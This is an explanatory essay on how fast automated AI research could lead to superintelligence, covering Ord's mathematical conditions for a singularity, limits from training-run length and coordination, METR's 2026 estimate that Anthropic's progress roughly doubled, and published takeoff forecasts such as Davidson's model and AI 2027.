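Suppose every round takes three months. Only 16 rounds fit into four years, and each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement after four years is finite, even if every round makes the system a trillion times better. The same is true if round lengths vary but never fall below some minimum.

Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to the system's ability, A. Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these are true:

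- **Zeno condition:** the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time, so infinitely many rounds fit into it.
- **Boundlessness condition:** the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

In symbols:

A(t) has a singularity ⇔ ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date. If the total gain has a finite limit, even infinitely many rounds can't exceed it. If the lengths have a finite sum and the total gain has no limit, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and A passes every level before then.

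A process that far exceeds one condition but fails the other still has no singularity. Ord gives two examples, worked out here with A starting at 1 and a first round of one year. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The round lengths add up to infinity, so there is no singularity, but after four rounds, or about two years, A has more than 600 digits. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This meets both conditions, but A takes about 100 years to reach infinity and is only about 70 after 50 years. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast A grows over any period that matters to people.

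The boundlessness condition may fail too. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes Zenil's result that language models trained on their own output can't improve without limit unless they keep receiving outside information or gain the ability to build symbolic models.

### Solomonoff's doublings, with a floor

Solomonoff (1985) described shrinking rounds of improvement in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that adding enough AIs to double the computer science community would shorten the halving time to two years. As computing got cheaper, the same money would buy more AI researchers, who would make computing cheaper still. His equations reached infinity after 4.6, 11.1 or 21.5 years, depending on how much people spent. He took this as a sign that the equations had broken down, but thought the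 research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within 11 years.

Ord uses a simpler version in which the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so that speed reaches infinity at year 4. These are the same numbers as in the illustration Chalmers quotes from Yudkowsky. The table compares this version with one in which every doubling takes at least three months.

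| Doubling | Total gain | Length without a floor | Finished | Length with a floor | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2-fold | 2 years | Year 2 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 2nd | 4-fold | 1 year | Year 3 | 1 year | Year 3 |
| 3rd | 8-fold | 6 months | Year 3.5 | 6 months | Year 3.5 |
| 4th | 16-fold | 3 months | Year 3.75 | 3 months | Year 3.75 |
| 5th | 32-fold | 6 weeks | 6 weeks before year 4 | 3 months | Year 4 |
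| 10th | 1,000-fold | 34 hours | 34 hours before year 4 | 3 months | Year 5.25 |
| 20th | 1 million-fold | 2 minutes | 2 minutes before year 4 | 3 months | Year 7.75 |

With the floor, only five doublings are complete by year 4, so computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. The two versions are identical until year 3.75, so nobody could use the record of progress to distinguish them until three months before the supposed infinity. After that, computers in the version with a floor get 16 times as fast every year.

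In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Speed then grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady rate, but reaches infinity in a finite time if computers add it at a rate proportional to their own speed. His *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) showed that in a continuous equation where growth depends on a power of the current level, any power above 1 produces a singularity.

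Moravec also found that computers don't have to double in speed each generation for the total time to stay finite. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.6 times the length of the first round. If it is only n times as fast, they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity.

### Generation time and doubling time

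Forecasters usually measure progress by its *doubling time*, which combines how long a round takes with how much it achieves:

doubling time = generation time ÷ number of doublings in the round

A round that doubles ability in one month has the same doubling time as a round that quadruples it in two months. But the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time, the length of each round, stays the same. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds improve a system 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. The doubling time falls from three months to 11 days within a year, and the system ends the year about 33,000 times better. Growth is faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity. If the pattern continued for a second year, the total gain would be a 77-digit number, so growth could be enormous even without a singularity.

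In the continuous equations, growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, but only in a narrow range of cases. When rounds have a minimum length, faster-than-exponential growth never reaches infinity. Ord warns against inferring a singularity from rising growth rates. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity.

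Doubling time also depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the logarithmic Elo scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Generation time doesn't have this problem because it is measured in days.

Some measures of AI progress could reach infinity without the AI being superintelligent. An AI that fails at one task in ten averages ten attempts per failure. At one failure in a hundred, it averages a hundred, and if it never fails, the figure is infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. If so, an infinite time horizon would show only that an AI had perfected the kinds of task in the test.

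Real companies keep looking for improvements while a model trains, so their rounds overlap. But the result doesn't depend on the rounds being separate. Ord also describes a continuous equation in which today's progress depends on how capable AI was some time ago, with the delay representing generation time. He finds it slightly less accurate than separate rounds, but it leads to the same conclusion. With a fixed delay, growth can still be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay between an improvement and the greater research productivity it brings.

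### What sets the minimum today?

The length of a round depends on what AI is improving. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, finding a better way to train models takes months, and improving a model's *scaffolding*, the software that lets it use tools and organise its work, takes seconds. An AI could redesign its scaffolding thousands of times a day, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

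Training is probably the most important constraint. Chan and colleagues report that runs can take three months or more. Until recently, runs were getting longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the time leading companies spent training a language model had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculated that, at recent rates of progress, runs longer than 8.6 months aren't worthwhile, because the extra training time doesn't make up for starting earlier with older chips and methods.

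That calculation also suggests that faster progress would shorten training runs. If software improved ten times as fast as it does now, the longest worthwhile run would last about a month. Training runs have grown longer in the past, but this is weak evidence that long runs are unavoidable, because companies chose them when progress was slow enough that they lost little by waiting.

Experiments take time as well, because researchers often need one result before they can design the next test. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this serial depth. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten a sequence of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last. A company also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once, because even if each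 of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models.

A company can put a finished model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Safety testing could add a delay that faster computers wouldn't remove. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test AI systems before companies use them internally. If the tests took a month, each round of improvement would take at least that long, however quickly the company trained the new system.

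### Ways to shorten a round

A company can improve an existing model through post-training, better prompts and better scaffolding, all of which take much less time than training a new model from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement these methods can produce.

An AI company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training initially takes two months and AI researchers then make it 30 times as efficient. The company could use a tenfold gain to train a more powerful model and the remaining threefold gain to finish in 20 days. They argue that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero, so retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

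Ord accepts that this would work for a while but expects training time to reach a limit. He seems right about the limit, because training requires steps in sequence and each step takes time. But a limit of a few hours would make little difference to how soon superintelligence arrives.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates the delay caused by retraining. His best guess is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, it has to double about six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the training time instead of improving the AI. The acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. Retraining has a much larger effect in the most extreme scenarios, where the company needs two doublings instead of one.

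This estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while training still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The company uses half its computing power to find better methods and half to keep training the same AI. Even with improving methods, new training takes a while to outweigh the 100 days of training the AI has already had. The table shows how many months Davidson's model takes to reach infinity.

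| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs get shorter first or companies can improve AI a lot without retraining. His main comparison uses the middle row, in which retraining lengthens the explosion from five months to 16. His own best guess of five doublings is closer to the top row, where the explosion takes more than two years. Chan and colleagues' values imply about 2.6 doublings, closer to the middle row.

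The infinities in this model come from treating training as continuous, and a minimum round length would remove them. The comparison between columns is more useful, and suggests that the length of training runs when AI takes over research could matter about as much as how strongly the improvements reinforce one another.

### How many researchers can work at once?

Automated research could also slow down because a company has more AI researchers than it can use. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once.

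He calls such tools *parallelization technology*. They help people or AIs divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, are an example. In his model, the scarcer of researchers and parallelization technology limits useful research effort. A company with 100 million AI researchers and the means to coordinate only a million would gain nothing from the other 99 million.

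Standard models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. If the workforce grows faster than the ability to coordinate it, three outcomes are possible.

| How fast coordination improves | What happens after full automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the research workforce grows | The explosion proceeds as in the standard models |
| Faster than the technology under study, but slower than the workforce grows | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
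| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before but doesn't keep accelerating |

Past estimates of r can't show which outcome to expect. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so there is little historical evidence about what happens when researchers are abundant. To find out when additional AI agents stop helping, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of them the same problem, such as making NanoGPT cheaper to train, and the same amount of time to work on it.

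The limit might be far away. Copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records, so switching from human to AI researchers could greatly increase how many can work together. The limit also applies mainly to the number of researchers. A company could still speed up research by making each AI more capable or making its AIs think less alike. Trammell notes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

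### From rounds to years

The length of the transition also depends on how many rounds it requires. Davidson and Houlden roughly equate superintelligence in every cognitive field with ten years of progress after full automation, or a ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute. The table shows how long that would take if every round had the same length and brought the same gain.

| Gain per round | Rounds needed | Three-month rounds | One-month rounds | One-week rounds |
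|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 34 | 8.5 years | 2.8 years | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 10 | 2.5 years | 10 months | 10 weeks |
| 100-fold | 5 | 15 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |

A tenfold gain every three months is about eight times as fast as software alone has recently improved AI. Davidson and Houlden's central run starts with the same speed-up. If a company could sustain that pace, three-month rounds would take it to superintelligence in two and a half years. Shortening the rounds to a month would do little unless each still brought a large gain. If each shorter round produced only a third as many improvements, the company would find them no faster, though it could use them sooner.

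A minimum round length therefore rules out an infinite rate of progress, but it doesn't by itself mean the transition would take years rather than months. That would require rounds to stay months long and bring only small gains, perhaps because experiments have to run in sequence or the company can't coordinate its AI researchers. Ord stresses that progress could be dangerously fast without accelerating. If automation made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade.

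He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how much training runs and experiments slow progress, because there is no direct evidence on this.

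## Has the acceleration already begun?

AI was already speeding up AI research in 2026, though no company had fully automated it. The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Superintelligence could be a year or two away if the pace keeps rising as AI improves, but the same progress would take about six years if the pace stays at twice the old one.

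### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, which matters because such a model can already be helping to build its successor. METR did not ask to try those models itself. Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI for the work but did not pay it.

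The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also weighed evidence that it couldn't publish, and said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

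Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

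Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, and METR has some reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Still, METR did criticise the redactions, and published a separate review that disputes part of Anthropic's account.

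### What is a point on the index worth?

A simple average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because different models take different tests and harder tests keep replacing easier ones. The index instead estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, much as an exam board might compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI uses a two-parameter statistical model for this kind of comparison. In its standard form, the expected score is:

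score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope, a, of 0.2. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, a model at 160 scores 88%, and a model at 170 scores 98%. One extra percentage point on the benchmark corresponds to only 0.2 points of ability near the middle, but to 3.5 points between 98% and 99%. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress, so a few errors in the answer key of a nearly solved benchmark could look like two months of progress. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to their maximum scores.

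The statistical model also can't show that gaining ten points at 160 is as hard as gaining ten at 140. That depends on how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, which researchers have to assume. When METR tried other assumptions and choices of method, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only errors in the models' scores, not this uncertainty.

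The estimate also depends on which models are included. With all developers' models, METR's estimate falls to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the company's later progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Data from public models alone would also be consistent with a single jump in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the pace of progress.

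A general index may also miss improvements that are particularly important for AI research. An unreleased model in Anthropic's August risk report was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos Preview on the index, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

AI's time horizon provides less support for a recent acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that time horizons now double about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. The time horizon grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so growth across these three models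 was very fast but did not speed up.

The time horizon is also becoming harder to measure. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could detect.

The speed-up came earlier than many people expected. The essay *METR Time Horizons* extrapolated to time horizons of about six months in early 2028, which it guessed would be enough for AI companies to double their pace of research. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

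### How much of it was AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If that share applies to the increase in pace, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR thinks causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later.

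METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. That leaves the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

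software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If labour and computing power both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that proportion to METR's 80% would attribute about 44% of the acceleration to AI's labour. Tadepalli concludes only that the share is below half.

Even if a large part of the acceleration needed extra computing power, AI's help could still have been the original cause, since it may be the reason Anthropic found it worthwhile to run more experiments. But the next doubling of the pace would then be harder to achieve than METR's 80% implies, because software can improve much faster than a company can obtain chips.

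### Eight times the code

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

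Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold increase implies for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their total output rises by the coding increase raised to the power of the time share:

researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa's estimate barely depends on how easily extra code can make up for less of other kinds of work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across these cases. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved much of their time to other tasks. For them still to produce eight times as much code, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast, which freed a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they will have spent most of their time coding, so AI need only have made it about five times as fast.

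The quality of the code matters much more. In a METR experiment in early 2025, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Adjusting for that would reduce Anthropic's increase from eightfold to about 4.4-fold. Some of the code may also do things nobody would have bothered to do by hand, such as drawing a diagram of a project's tasks. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought the real increase might be closer to 2.5-fold once such work is discounted.

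Speeding up researchers also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments still need computing power. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to each case, assuming no increase in computing power.

| Assumption about the eightfold increase in code | Researcher speed-up | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is useful, and AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
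| All of it is useful | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same result | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Only a 2.5-fold increase is useful | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone made researchers about 2.5 times as fast, which implies a research speed-up of about 1.7. That is still too small to explain METR's result, because faster research speeds up only the software, and the growth in training hardware has not sped up. If software used to supply half of all progress, improving it 1.7 times as fast would raise the overall pace by only about a third. Better models since the spring, AI's help with work other than coding, larger experiments and hiring could account for the rest, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

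Staff surveys give higher numbers. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, staff voting with emoji reactions in informal polls put the speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a METR experiment in 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, and AI has improved enormously since then, but their error is a good reason to give the self-reported figure of 12 little weight.

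### Doing research and choosing it

The gains are largest on tasks that someone has already defined. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

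AI has improved at deciding what to do next, but its lead there is much less clear. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when researchers had made a poor choice and asked its models to suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the suggestion from one model, Mythos Preview, 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researchers' choices had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A company that always followed the AI's choices would therefore replace many good decisions as well as bad ones.

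In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic researchers described early signs that it might soon.

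Anthropic says that faster coding has already made human review of code a bottleneck, and that its employees now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. AI can help with the review. Claude already reviews each proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures on its website.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for forecasts, but it is one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

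### A threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy, in the version in force since July 2026, sets a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. The company reaches it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

For most of 2026, Anthropic said that the acceleration was less than a doubling, and in April it said the acceleration was well short of that. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusions. METR thought the report's staff survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it.

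In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa describes a private version that was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

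METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in either number, so Anthropic's public wording was misleading about how close the models were to the threshold.

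In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. Under the policy, an expected speed-up is enough to meet the threshold, and Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models. It did not say that current models had already produced the required speed-up.

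METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had also met the threshold by observation. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow for part of METR's baseline period. If so, twice METR's baseline rate would be less than twice the policy's.

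### Superintelligence within a year?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

| What speeds up | Assumption | Speed-up |
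|---|---|---|
| All progress in capabilities | METR's central estimate is right | 2 times |
| Software progress | Hardware for training keeps growing at its old rate, so software supplies the whole increase | 2 to 3 times |
| Research labour, at first | Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally | 4 to 9 times |
| Research labour, today | Faster research has already used up some of the easier ideas | About 10 times |

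The software speed-up has to be larger than the overall one. If hardware and software each used to supply half of the progress, software must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If software supplied two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Labour then has to increase by the square of that figure, because in Cotra's model doubling the labour makes software progress only 1.4 times as fast. She compares a tenfold increase to putting researchers in a bubble where they experience ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate.

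Cotra's estimate of ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but this agreement isn't strong evidence. The staff figure comes from emoji votes, and hers depends heavily on the weight she gives to computing power. If computing power accounted for two-thirds of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, labour would initially have had to increase by a factor of between eight and 27. But if Anthropic greatly increased the computing power available for experiments, as Tadepalli suggests, a much smaller increase in labour would be enough.

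The forecast also assumes that acceleration compounds. Better AI makes researchers faster, so they build still better AI sooner. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation on this basis gives superintelligence within a year.

The length of the transition to superintelligence depends on today's pace of progress, how much more progress is needed, and how much the pace rises along the way. Davidson and Houlden place superintelligence in every cognitive field roughly ten years of progress beyond the full automation of AI research. An extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, which Mowshowitz quotes, suggests AI could plausibly be near full automation at the end of 2027, after about two more years of progress at twice the old pace. Together, these make 12 years of progress. The table assumes that a year of progress on Anthropic's index equals one of Davidson and Houlden's years, which is a rough approximation.

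| What happens to the pace, starting at twice the old one | Time to make 12 years of progress |
|---|---|
| It doubles after every year of progress | 1 year |
| It doubles after every two years of progress | 2 years |
| It doubles after one year of progress, then stays at four times the old pace | 3 years 3 months |
| It stays at twice the old pace | 6 years |

In the one-year case, the first year of progress takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks, and so on. If the pace rose smoothly instead of in steps, the one-year case would shorten to about nine months and the two-year case to about 17 months.

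Anthropic's recent record is closer to the two-year case. Its pace doubled while it made about two years of progress, and not all of that increase came from AI. Even this reading goes beyond what METR measured, because METR compared the average pace before and after October 2025, which doesn't show that the pace was still rising at the end.

In Cotra's own model, each further doubling of the pace also takes much more research labour. If hardware and software used to contribute equally and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling the old pace requires software to improve three times as fast as before, which takes nine times the labour. Reaching four times the old pace requires software to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the labour. Reaching eight times the old pace takes 225 times the labour, before allowing for ideas that are harder to find. AI probably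 couldn't supply that much while people still choose the experiments and review the results, but it conceivably could once it no longer depends on people, because a company could run millions of copies.

Bottlenecks could limit the acceleration however much labour AI supplied. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds and the elasticity of substitution is 0.83, unlimited labour would make software improve only seven to eight times as fast. The overall pace would then level off at a little over four times the old one, and superintelligence would take more than three years instead of one.

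The pace seems less likely to stay at two until superintelligence, because that would mean AI could take over all the research without making it any faster than it is today. But the starting figure could be wrong. If the pace stayed constant, the same progress would take a little over nine years at METR's low figure of 1.3 and four years at its high figure of three.

The distance to superintelligence is also uncertain. If it is four years of progress further away, reaching it takes two years longer at a constant doubled pace, but only about two hours longer in the one-year case.

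The index may not show which course Anthropic is on until late in the year. The one-year case and the constant pace are identical for the first six months. After nine months they differ by only half a year of progress, which is less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for the past year. Six weeks later the gap is a year and a quarter, and in the one-year case superintelligence is then only six weeks away.

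## How long do the published forecasts give it?

Forecasts of the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence range from about one year to more than three. Even the fastest forecast gives at least a 10% chance that reaching superintelligence through better software alone would take over 70 years. Forecasters have data on how quickly AI has improved, but they mostly have to guess how much faster AI would make the research and how much research is left to do.

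### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy put about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate them all, with superintelligence less than a year later. His model divides the work of improving AI software and hardware into many tasks. It estimates how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from doing a fifth of these tasks to doing all of them, then simulates how long that growth would take. If the increase were 10,000-fold, at tenfold a year it would take four years without help from AI. But AI that can do a fifth of the tasks already helps a little, and it helps more as it takes over others, so the later tenfold increases arrive sooner.

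The model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Davidson doesn't claim that his model accurately describes progress after AI has automated all AI research, so the final year is more his judgement than a result of the calculation.

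### AI 2027: human time divided by an AI speed-up

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI going from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the calculation in *Takeoff Forecast*, starting from a *superhuman coder* that is assumed to arrive in March 2027. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 of these AIs for each of its human researchers, and each AI would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

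The next milestone, a *superhuman AI researcher*, meets the same standard for all AI research. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher. Superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long the company's people would need if they had no help from AI and no additional staff or chips. They then divide that time by the speed-up AI would provide.

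If the first step, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, takes any time, the median estimate is that people would need four years. Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15% chance that the superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. They see a 25% chance that it would lack only some training on research tasks, which people could provide in about two years. In the remaining 60% of cases, the training would need much more computing power or a scientific advance, and people would need about five years.

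A superhuman coder would make AI research about five times as fast. Coding itself would be about 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. A superhuman researcher would make the research 25 times as fast, an estimate based mainly on surveys of AI researchers.

Four years of work takes about ten months at five times the speed and two months at 25 times. The speed-up grows during the step, so the answer is somewhere in between. If it grows by the same percentage with each equal amount of progress, then:

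time with AI = (time for people ÷ s) × (1 − 1/k) ÷ ln k

Here s is the speed-up at the start of the step, and k is the factor by which it grows by the end. With both equal to 5, the step takes 0.4 years, or just under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a lower median, 0.3 years, because it includes a 15% chance that the step takes no time. The table applies the same formula to all three steps.

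| Step | People alone | AI speed-up, start to end | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |
| Total | 118 years | | 10 months |

The published median is longer, about a year. This is because the simulation draws each duration from a wide range, and a very long delay lengthens the total far more than a very short one reduces it.

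The ranges for the later steps are so wide that the medians mean little. People alone would need 95 years for the last step in the median case, but the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Part of this spread comes from assuming that hardware stays fixed, when in reality a company that got stuck would keep buying chips.

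On episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland called the estimates of human time the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the steps, and Lifland roughly extrapolated them to the others. The team made the takeoff forecast late in the project, when doubling or halving the speed of the story's takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but Lifland says it mainly explained the team's reasoning. The agreement between the forecast and the story is therefore not evidence for either.

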